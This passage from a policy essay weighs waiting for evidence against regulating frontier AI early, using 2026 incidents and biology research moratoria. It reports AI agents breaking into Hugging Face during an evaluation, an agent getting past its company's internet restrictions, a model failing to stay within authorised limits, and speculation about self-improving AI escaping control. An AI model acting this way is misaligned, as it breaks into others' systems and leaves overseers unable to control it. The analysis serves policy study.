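With T at 12 months, s at 1.5 and d at 1.8, the next two improvements take about 14 and 17 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If s is 1.8 and d is 1.5, they take 10 and about 8 months, and the intervals keep shrinking. In theory, this second series would produce an unlimited number of improvements within 72 months, but shortages of chips, data or time for experiments would presumably stop it first.

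Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's later assessment does not refute this, because it measured a change of pace over one year, which does not show whether the pace will keep rising.

If the pace of AI development doubles once, regulators have half as much time to act, and they can adjust by starting earlier. But no fixed head start would be enough for long if a self-sustaining feedback loop kept shortening that time.

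### What stays open at each pace

When research speeds up, companies make more progress before a new law takes effect. If a law takes 12 months to become binding, a company working at twice its earlier pace makes 24 months of progress in that time, measured at the old rate. At METR's low estimate of the speedup, it makes about 16 months of progress, and at the high estimate, 36. At the doubled pace, a company would make 46 months of progress during the 23-month wait for Illinois's audit duty to take effect.

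The table shows who could probably still act at each stage if a government passed no new law until it saw evidence of danger.

| Stage | At the pace before October 2025 | At twice that pace | If AI improves itself without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | The company at once; legislators in time for later models | The company; a new law would probably miss several models | The company, if its staff can still understand and stop the work |
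| Use inside the company | The company; invited evaluators can warn others | The company; evaluators may describe models it has already replaced | The company, on the same condition |
| Release on the company's servers | The company and the European Commission | The same, if the Commission investigates quickly | The same, but this may be too late for harm inside the company |
| Publication of weights | The company beforehand, nobody afterwards | The same, with less time to decide | The same, with very little time |
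| Spread | Existing regulators, for most ordinary harms | The same, though attackers may move first | Uncertain |

Slow adoption therefore gives a government more time to intervene at the last stage than at the earlier ones. It gives much less reason to expect that the government can act on training or internal use, where a government that has not created powers in advance depends on the company.

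The last column is the most speculative, but even Narayanan treats it as an exception. In earlier remarks that O'Reilly quotes, he did not expect recursive self-improvement to break the pattern of slow adoption. By July 2026 he was saying that his framework held unless something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break. He still expected slow economic effects, because a company cannot speed up a ten-year clinical trial from inside its laboratory. In September, however, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement is where people could lose control of AI, and that it is a better target for regulation than computing power.

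To estimate how fast one AI company was progressing, METR needed 11 weeks and the company's full cooperation. If AI systems ever produce a new generation of models in less than 11 weeks, an outside investigation of that length will describe models that the company has already replaced. Someone with the power to stop the work would then have to be present while it was happening.

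## Whether evidence of danger brought safeguards in 2026

The case for waiting depends on governments acting once they have good evidence of danger. Two events in 2026 partly test whether they do. In April, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into another company's systems. Both dangers already existed, so officials could not dismiss them as speculation.

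### Claude Mythos Preview and two executive orders

The public learned of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but outsiders could check part of the claim because the maintainers of OpenBSD and two other programs had already fixed the flaws Anthropic described.

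Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public. It gave access to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

The White House took longer to respond. It drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) calls the draft modest because it contained no penalties or licensing. Trump nevertheless cancelled the signing on 21 May, after the White House had invited AI executives to attend. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who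 reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. His objection was to slowing American companies, so more evidence about Mythos Preview would not have resolved it.

Twelve days later Trump signed a similar order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires federal agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences, help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain better ones, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. For developers, it offers only a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part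 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The government therefore responded to Mythos Preview mainly by improving defences, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The order also cut the voluntary access period to a third of its length in the May draft. It was still a real change for this administration. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes it as the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models.

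### An export ban that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the administration used existing export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities as its already restricted Mythos model but more safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

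The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026). This argument from marginal risk is a good one if the facts are right. Outsiders could not easily judge it because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no detailed explanation and officials had described the problem only verbally.

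Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The Commerce Secretary lifted the ban on 30 June, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

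The ban is good evidence that a government can act within days if it already has a suitable power. But by Anthropic's account it was hasty and badly aimed, the faults that opponents of early legislation fear, even though no legislature had passed anything. A government without a law designed for dangerous models may have to use one designed for something else. The ban restricted access to two finished models and did not cover the training of new ones.

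### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

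OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the incident on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than steal the answers, so the incident is weak evidence that AI systems seek power. It is still strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents and not realise it for a week.

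OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

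Despite these measures, an agent in training at OpenAI got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any work in which they used tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the wider pause to the September incident, while Associated Press attributed it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI responded within five days if Press Trust of India is right, but took weeks or longer if Associated Press is.

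OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company acted on evidence before any customer had the model, as supporters of waiting would hope.

But OpenAI may have had evidence well before July. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, counting from 20 July understates how long the company took to act.

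Official inquiries followed more slowly. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened one into OpenAI in early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of the leading laboratories, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it did not start as a response. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The request was not legally binding.

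### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

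The accord commits each company to stopping its models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways, the kind of failure that occurred in July. It also covers training, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts. Its weakness is enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no government-appointed auditor or single testing method and is not a law, though Trump called it "morally binding".

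The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord does not identify a finding or an incident that would justify doing so. Amodei could therefore sign it and call it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports.

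### How long each response took

The table counts days from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and from OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in.

| Response | Mythos Preview, from 7 April | Hugging Face, from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| First precaution by the company | Same day: no general release | Same day: OpenAI moved to contain the agents |
| Further voluntary step by the company | About 9 weeks: wide release of Fable 5 with added safeguards | 29 days: OpenAI announced a training pause |
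| Voluntary federal measure | 56 days: the June order | 71 days: the White House accord |
| Binding federal restriction on a developer | 66 days: the export ban, lifted 18 days later | None by 4 December (137 days) |
| Federal law on frontier AI safety | None by 4 December (241 days) | None by 4 December (137 days) |

The export ban is a doubtful example, because the government was reacting to a reported weakness in Fable 5 rather than to the April announcement itself. Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act three days after OpenAI's discovery, but they must have drafted most of it earlier.

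Eight months was also little time to expect a federal law. Even at the pace of the quickest state law, a Congress that started work on 8 April would not have finished before March 2027.

### How opponents of regulation read the same events

Trump treated the year's incidents as a problem the industry could manage without slowing down. Three days before the accord, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). At the signing he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The pauses give this view some support, since no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to make them. But the failures were in the companies' own controls, and OpenAI had to deal with another within weeks of resuming its largest run.

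According to Lee, Sacks had already called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" in October 2025. Someone who shares this view could see the Mythos announcement the same way, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic also planned to charge participants for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

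The charge is a reason for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims. But it does not account for the flaws that software maintainers repaired, and it hardly applies to Hugging Face, where the evidence embarrassed the company that produced it. It is also hard to reconcile with the lobbying in May, when Musk and Zuckerberg, who run two of the largest developers, opposed even a voluntary scheme. They had little reason to do so if the leading developers wanted federal rules to protect their position. The charge could still be true of Anthropic alone.

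### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate, so a bill with every Democrat's support would still need four Republican votes.

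Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes in the Senate, since several Republican senators, including Hawley, already want action. A presidential veto is a much larger obstacle. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so supporters would need to win over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that a bill weak enough to attract them would not be especially useful.

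Some of the evidence that voters want limits on frontier AI is weaker than it seems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about model testing. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists job losses, utility bills and children's safety as the AI issues on which candidates campaigned. In a September poll with a more relevant question, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

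Democrats have not agreed on what to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author has not accepted the changes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones.

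Despite the veto, Congress can attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to block, and its committees can question company staff under oath. Wiblin wants them to ask what safety tests the companies ran but did not publish, and how a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate and withhold money but is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature. The elections have therefore improved the prospects for gathering evidence more than for binding limits, at least until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

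A new law would also come late. If the new Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved as quickly as the fastest state, the bill's duties would take effect around December 2027, about 20 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Whether waiting worked

Supporters of waiting can make a reasonable case from these events. Both companies took precautions as soon as they understood the danger, and neither event became a catastrophe. The administration signed a voluntary scheme less than two weeks after cancelling one. Congress did not rush through a law that might have focused on cyberattacks and missed the next problem.

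This case depends heavily on the companies' own judgement. Anthropic kept the most capable version of Mythos restricted, but released a version with the same underlying capabilities to the public after about nine weeks, when it thought the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart training. The delays gave defenders time to repair software, but no public authority could have extended them except by improvising, as the administration did with export controls.

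The two cases may also make evidence of danger seem more likely to reach the public than it is. Anthropic chose to announce what Mythos Preview could do, and Hugging Face noticed that someone had attacked it. The table would not include a dangerous capability that a company kept quiet about or a break-in that nobody detected.

The export ban was binding while it lasted, so the opposite conclusion, that waiting failed because no binding federal limit followed, also needs qualifying. The outcome depended a good deal on one president, whose stated objection in May was competition with China. A government that accepted the need for rules but wanted more evidence might have acted differently. Still, the United States is an unusually important case because most of the companies involved are American.

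In the worked example, q was the chance that both the evidence and an effective rule would arrive in time. The events of 2026 are a reason to estimate the chances of evidence and of a rule following it separately. Suppose the evidence arrives in time in nine cases out of ten, but a government turns it into an effective rule in only half of those. Then q is 0.45, well below the 0.91 needed to justify waiting when the harm was 100 times the cost of the rule. Two cases are far too few to establish the real figures, but they make it hard to assume that a government with good evidence will nearly always act on it.

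Most of the binding rules that applied to frontier developers in 2026 came from legislatures that had acted without waiting for this evidence. California's SB 53 was in force before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. New York's governor had first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, although its duties do not begin until 2027. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents, but the law granting those powers had entered into force two years earlier. These laws contain few limits on training, so they might not have prevented the break-in, but they gave some authorities a right to information that federal officials could only request.

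Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that overcoming a veto will take another event at least as shocking. Legislators would then know less, on average, than those who work on the subject now, and the public might want to punish AI companies. He therefore wants experts to draft good legislation in advance, while they have time to think. Someone who wants stronger evidence before passing a law could still accept that advice, because drafting a bill takes few resources and would shorten the delay once the evidence arrived.

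## How biologists suspended research before harm was proved

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Biologists have several times stopped research when they only suspected danger. They did so for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, for experiments that make pathogens spread more easily, and most recently for mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist.

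### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA from different species and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. To copy the new molecules, they put them into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack warned that laboratory workers might be at risk if such genes got into *E. coli*. Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he stopped because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe.

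Other researchers continued, and by the summer of 1973 they had given *E. coli* an engineered antibiotic-resistance gene. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. For work with other animal DNA, they asked only that researchers think carefully first.

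The 11 signatories of this "Berg letter" admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The deferral was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods of preventing the molecules from spreading. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to oversee experiments on the hazards, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Because they deferred only some experiments and asked for others, they largely avoided cutting off research into the hazards.

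Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed it, even though nobody could enforce it. It probably helped that only a few groups could do the research, and that anyone who broke the moratorium could get credit for the results only by publishing them.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days the scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, ending a seven-month deferral.

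The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the highest level, researchers had to check such estimates by feeding the bacteria to animals.

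Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. NIH could enforce its guidelines because it funded most of the research and could withdraw the money. The guidelines are still a condition of NIH grants, according to NIH's summary of proposed changes (2026), so they do not automatically bind a company that takes no public funding.

The guidelines also allowed amendments. Within a few years researchers had enough experience with engineered genes to conclude that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but removes paperwork for low-risk research.

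### Whether Asilomar was an overreaction

James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, later said publicly that signing it had been a mistake. People who share his view argue that the moratorium and the expensive containment that followed were a response to an imaginary danger, since the feared infections never came. Berg, by contrast, thought that recombinant DNA technology may owe much of its success to the early caution. The National Library of Medicine, in an admiring account of Berg, adds that this caution did much to calm public fears.

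After NIH relaxed its rules, researchers handled engineered bacteria with far fewer precautions, and no known epidemic resulted. The critics are therefore probably right that most of the experiments posed little danger. The absence of harm under the earlier, strict rules could not show this, because the precautions might have prevented harm.

But this does not show that the 1974 decision was wrong, since nobody knew then whether the research was dangerous, and a short halt gave biologists time to investigate at little loss. Suppose a halt causes a loss of 1 and would prevent a harm of 1,000. The halt is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 0.1%. If the probability is 1%, at least 99 of 100 such halts will later look unnecessary, so a sensible policy of short halts would produce many that turn out to be needless.

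The critics can reply that a large enough imagined harm would justify any halt, and that the real burden was years of containment rather than the seven-month delay. This reply is stronger against an indefinite halt than against the one in the Berg letter, whose signatories arranged a meeting to reconsider it. The claim that caution won public trust is harder to assess, because nobody can observe how the public would have reacted without it.

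### Viruses that spread more easily

News emerged in late 2011 that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but had hardly ever passed between people. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape or that someone might copy the method.

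In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. They ended it when some governments had settled the safety conditions for the research, although researchers with American funding had to wait for new rules from their funders. The pause gave governments time to write these rules, but it did not produce a measurement of how likely an accident was.

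Anthony Fauci's institute at NIH funded research on infectious diseases. Wain-Hobson's *The Fauci factor* quotes him arguing in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that risky experiments could help scientists stay ahead of it. But he did not dismiss the risk as hypothetical, and he accepted that researchers had a duty to address people's concerns, even if the discussion delayed important work.

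Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that opposes such research, answers that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments. This objection is strong because Fauci's argument depends on that comparison. Wain-Hobson adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. This counts against one claimed benefit, but a study could still help people design vaccines or recognise dangerous mutations.

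The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. It also commissioned the study of risks and benefits that had been missing in 2011, though Wain-Hobson complains that it dealt mainly with biological risks. Funding resumed in December 2017, once the government had a procedure for reviewing individual proposals. By then officials knew more about how to review experiments, but scientists still disagreed about whether the most dangerous ones were worth doing.

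### American policy since 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, and NIH began carrying it out on 7 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House then missed its deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

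The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared in July. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review any project that only might lead to such an outcome before an agency can fund it. A researcher whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years for a failure to report.

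Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the resulting policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, said researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said he would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research.

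The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 partly support these complaints. About half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Suspending such work is a real drawback of too broad a definition, even if it was right to stop the most dangerous experiments.

Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends once agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, which CIDRAP expected in mid-November. Projects can then go through review, but the ban on funding dangerous work continues. None of this depends on anyone learning more about the danger, so the policy is much less useful than the Berg letter for resolving uncertainty.

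The government also has little power to stop research it does not fund. According to a footnote in the policy, a complete halt needs legislation. The policy exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use almost entirely left-handed amino acids, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, so viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it, and immune systems might fail to recognise it.

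In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species. According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by the hosts of a conference on the subject, the 38 authors expected the ability to make such bacteria to be at least a decade away. They opposed creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers (quoted in Common Dreams), and they asked funders not to support the work.

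Several scientists who signed the warning about mirror life had previously hoped to create it. One of them, George Church, had co-written a book that presented mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. The scientists had found no new organism and seen no accident, but they changed their minds after working through existing evidence about immunity and ecology in a 299-page technical report.

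Other scientists think the evidence is less clear. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025) reported the view of one scientist, Dr. Perrin, that the warning about mirror bacteria did not adequately cover how the immune system might respond or the many drugs that could help. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for concentrating on the dangers. Some scientists quoted in the *Science* report on American policy thought a ban was premature.

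Members of the group behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement against creating mirror life. So far, though, scientists have mostly given up an ambition. It is easier to give up a project ten years from success than one about to produce results, so this is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the moratorium of 1974.

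Governments and funders have moved more slowly. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. A UNESCO committee has since called for one. The American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research, so federal agencies cannot fund it. No binding worldwide rule exists, and many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger action by governments.

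The main practical dispute is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules have medical uses because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The same techniques that produce these molecules could eventually help someone build a whole mirror cell. A ban on only that final step would do almost no harm to medicine, but it might come too late if earlier work had already made the step easy. An earlier limit would be safer but would stop useful work.

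Progress has continued on those earlier steps. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, though it used ordinary rather than mirror chemistry. Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

Evidence that would justify ending the halt may be hard to get, because some of the feared effects cannot be confirmed without making the organism. Scientists can still test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, and a presentation published by the National Academies lists immune effects among subjects for further research. The results could weaken or strengthen the case for a ban, though critics and supporters may disagree about how well the response to a molecule predicts the response to a living cell.

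### How the cases compare

The entries on commercial stakes and detection are rough judgements, since nobody has measured either.

| Case | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Ease of detection | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few research groups | Low at the time | Fairly easy, since scientists published their results | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment |
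| Bird flu transmission, 2012–13 | A small field; 39 researchers signed | Low | Fairly easy, since few laboratories did the work | 60 days at first, then new safety rules |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Laboratories with federal funding | Low | Easy for the funder, hard for private work | A procedure for reviewing proposals |
| US policy since 2025 | Most American life science laboratories | Mixed, since some work leads to drugs and vaccines | Depends on honest declarations and audits | Guidance and a review body for suspended projects; none for the ban |
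| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | No team known to be pursuing them | Very low for the organism, higher for mirror molecules | Uncertain; sellers could monitor orders for mirror DNA | Compelling evidence of safety |

The voluntary halts worked best where a small number of researchers knew one another, published their findings and had little money to lose. Public funders could halt the work of more people, but only those who needed their grants. In every case the researchers or officials could lift the halt later, so a mistaken one would do fairly little harm.

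Two other features of the Berg letter are easier to copy than the small size of its field. It named particular experiments, whereas the American policy of 2026 relies on broad outcomes that researchers must predict. It also paired the halt with a plan for learning about the hazard. A date alone is a weaker end condition, because it can arrive before anyone has learned anything, as it did after the first 60 days of the flu pause.

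These are all cases in which people agreed to a halt, so they provide little evidence of how often such attempts fail. Compliance is also less certain than it appears from the record, because a laboratory that secretly broke a moratorium would not be in it.

### What AI research shares with these cases

Only a few companies can train frontier models, and their leading researchers know one another well enough to negotiate. The companies also depend on specialised chips, and suppliers could monitor orders for these much as sellers might monitor orders for mirror DNA. Unlike researchers who study mirror bacteria, AI researchers can test existing models for signs of danger without building the most dangerous one.

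AI research resembles biology much less in other respects. Biologists who broke a moratorium would usually have revealed it by publishing, but AI companies can keep new methods secret and use their most capable models internally for months. Public agencies don't fund most frontier AI research, so they can't stop it by withholding grants. AI companies also have far more money at stake, and according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

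AI research is also harder to divide into permitted and forbidden experiments. A mirror bacterium is recognisable, and it either exists or does not. But AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, and a company can increase that share gradually while using the same methods to improve ordinary products. The closest biological parallel is probably the unresolved dispute among scientists over how early to stop research that leads towards a mirror cell, which persists even though the final step has hardly any commercial value.

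The 1976 guidelines let researchers resume work at a stated level of protection that they could test, such as a survival rate of one in 100 million, but AI developers have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape its restrictions. OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause, confidence in additional safeguards, resembles the Berg letter's condition about adequate containment. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition, whereas the biologists of 1975 debated the question with researchers from other laboratories while journalists watched.

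## How disagreement about waiting affects joint suspension of research

Biologists probably had little to gain by breaking the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, whereas an AI laboratory has much more to gain by continuing while a rival stops. A laboratory that doubts the danger, or thinks a later halt would work just as well, may therefore refuse to join a suspension. Its refusal also changes what the more worried laboratories should do.

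### A game with two laboratories

A game with invented numbers shows how disagreement about waiting affects joint suspension. Two laboratories each decide whether to suspend a line of research. If both suspend, each gets 0. If both continue, each gets 5. If only one continues, it gets 8 because it takes business from its rival, which gets −3. If at least one continues, each laboratory also expects to lose 100p, where p is its own estimate of the probability of a disaster.

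If the other laboratory suspends, continuing is worth 8 − 100p and suspending is worth 0, so suspending is better only if p is above 0.08. If it continues, the danger exists anyway, so continuing is better by 8 whatever p is. A laboratory prefers both continuing to both suspending if 5 − 100p is above 0, or p is below 0.05.

| Laboratory's estimate of the danger | What it wants | What it does | What a joint suspension needs |
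|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both continue | Continues in any case | Persuasion or compensation |
| 5% to 8% | Both suspend | Breaks the suspension if it can | Enforcement |
| Above 8% | Both suspend | Suspends if sure enough that the other will | Verification |

Suppose a worried laboratory estimates p at 0.2 and a sceptical one at 0.02. The table gives each laboratory's expected result under its own estimate.

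| | Sceptical laboratory suspends | Sceptical laboratory continues |
|---|---|---|
| Worried laboratory suspends | Worried 0, sceptical 0 | Worried −23, sceptical 6 |
| Worried laboratory continues | Worried −12, sceptical −5 | Worried −15, sceptical 3 |

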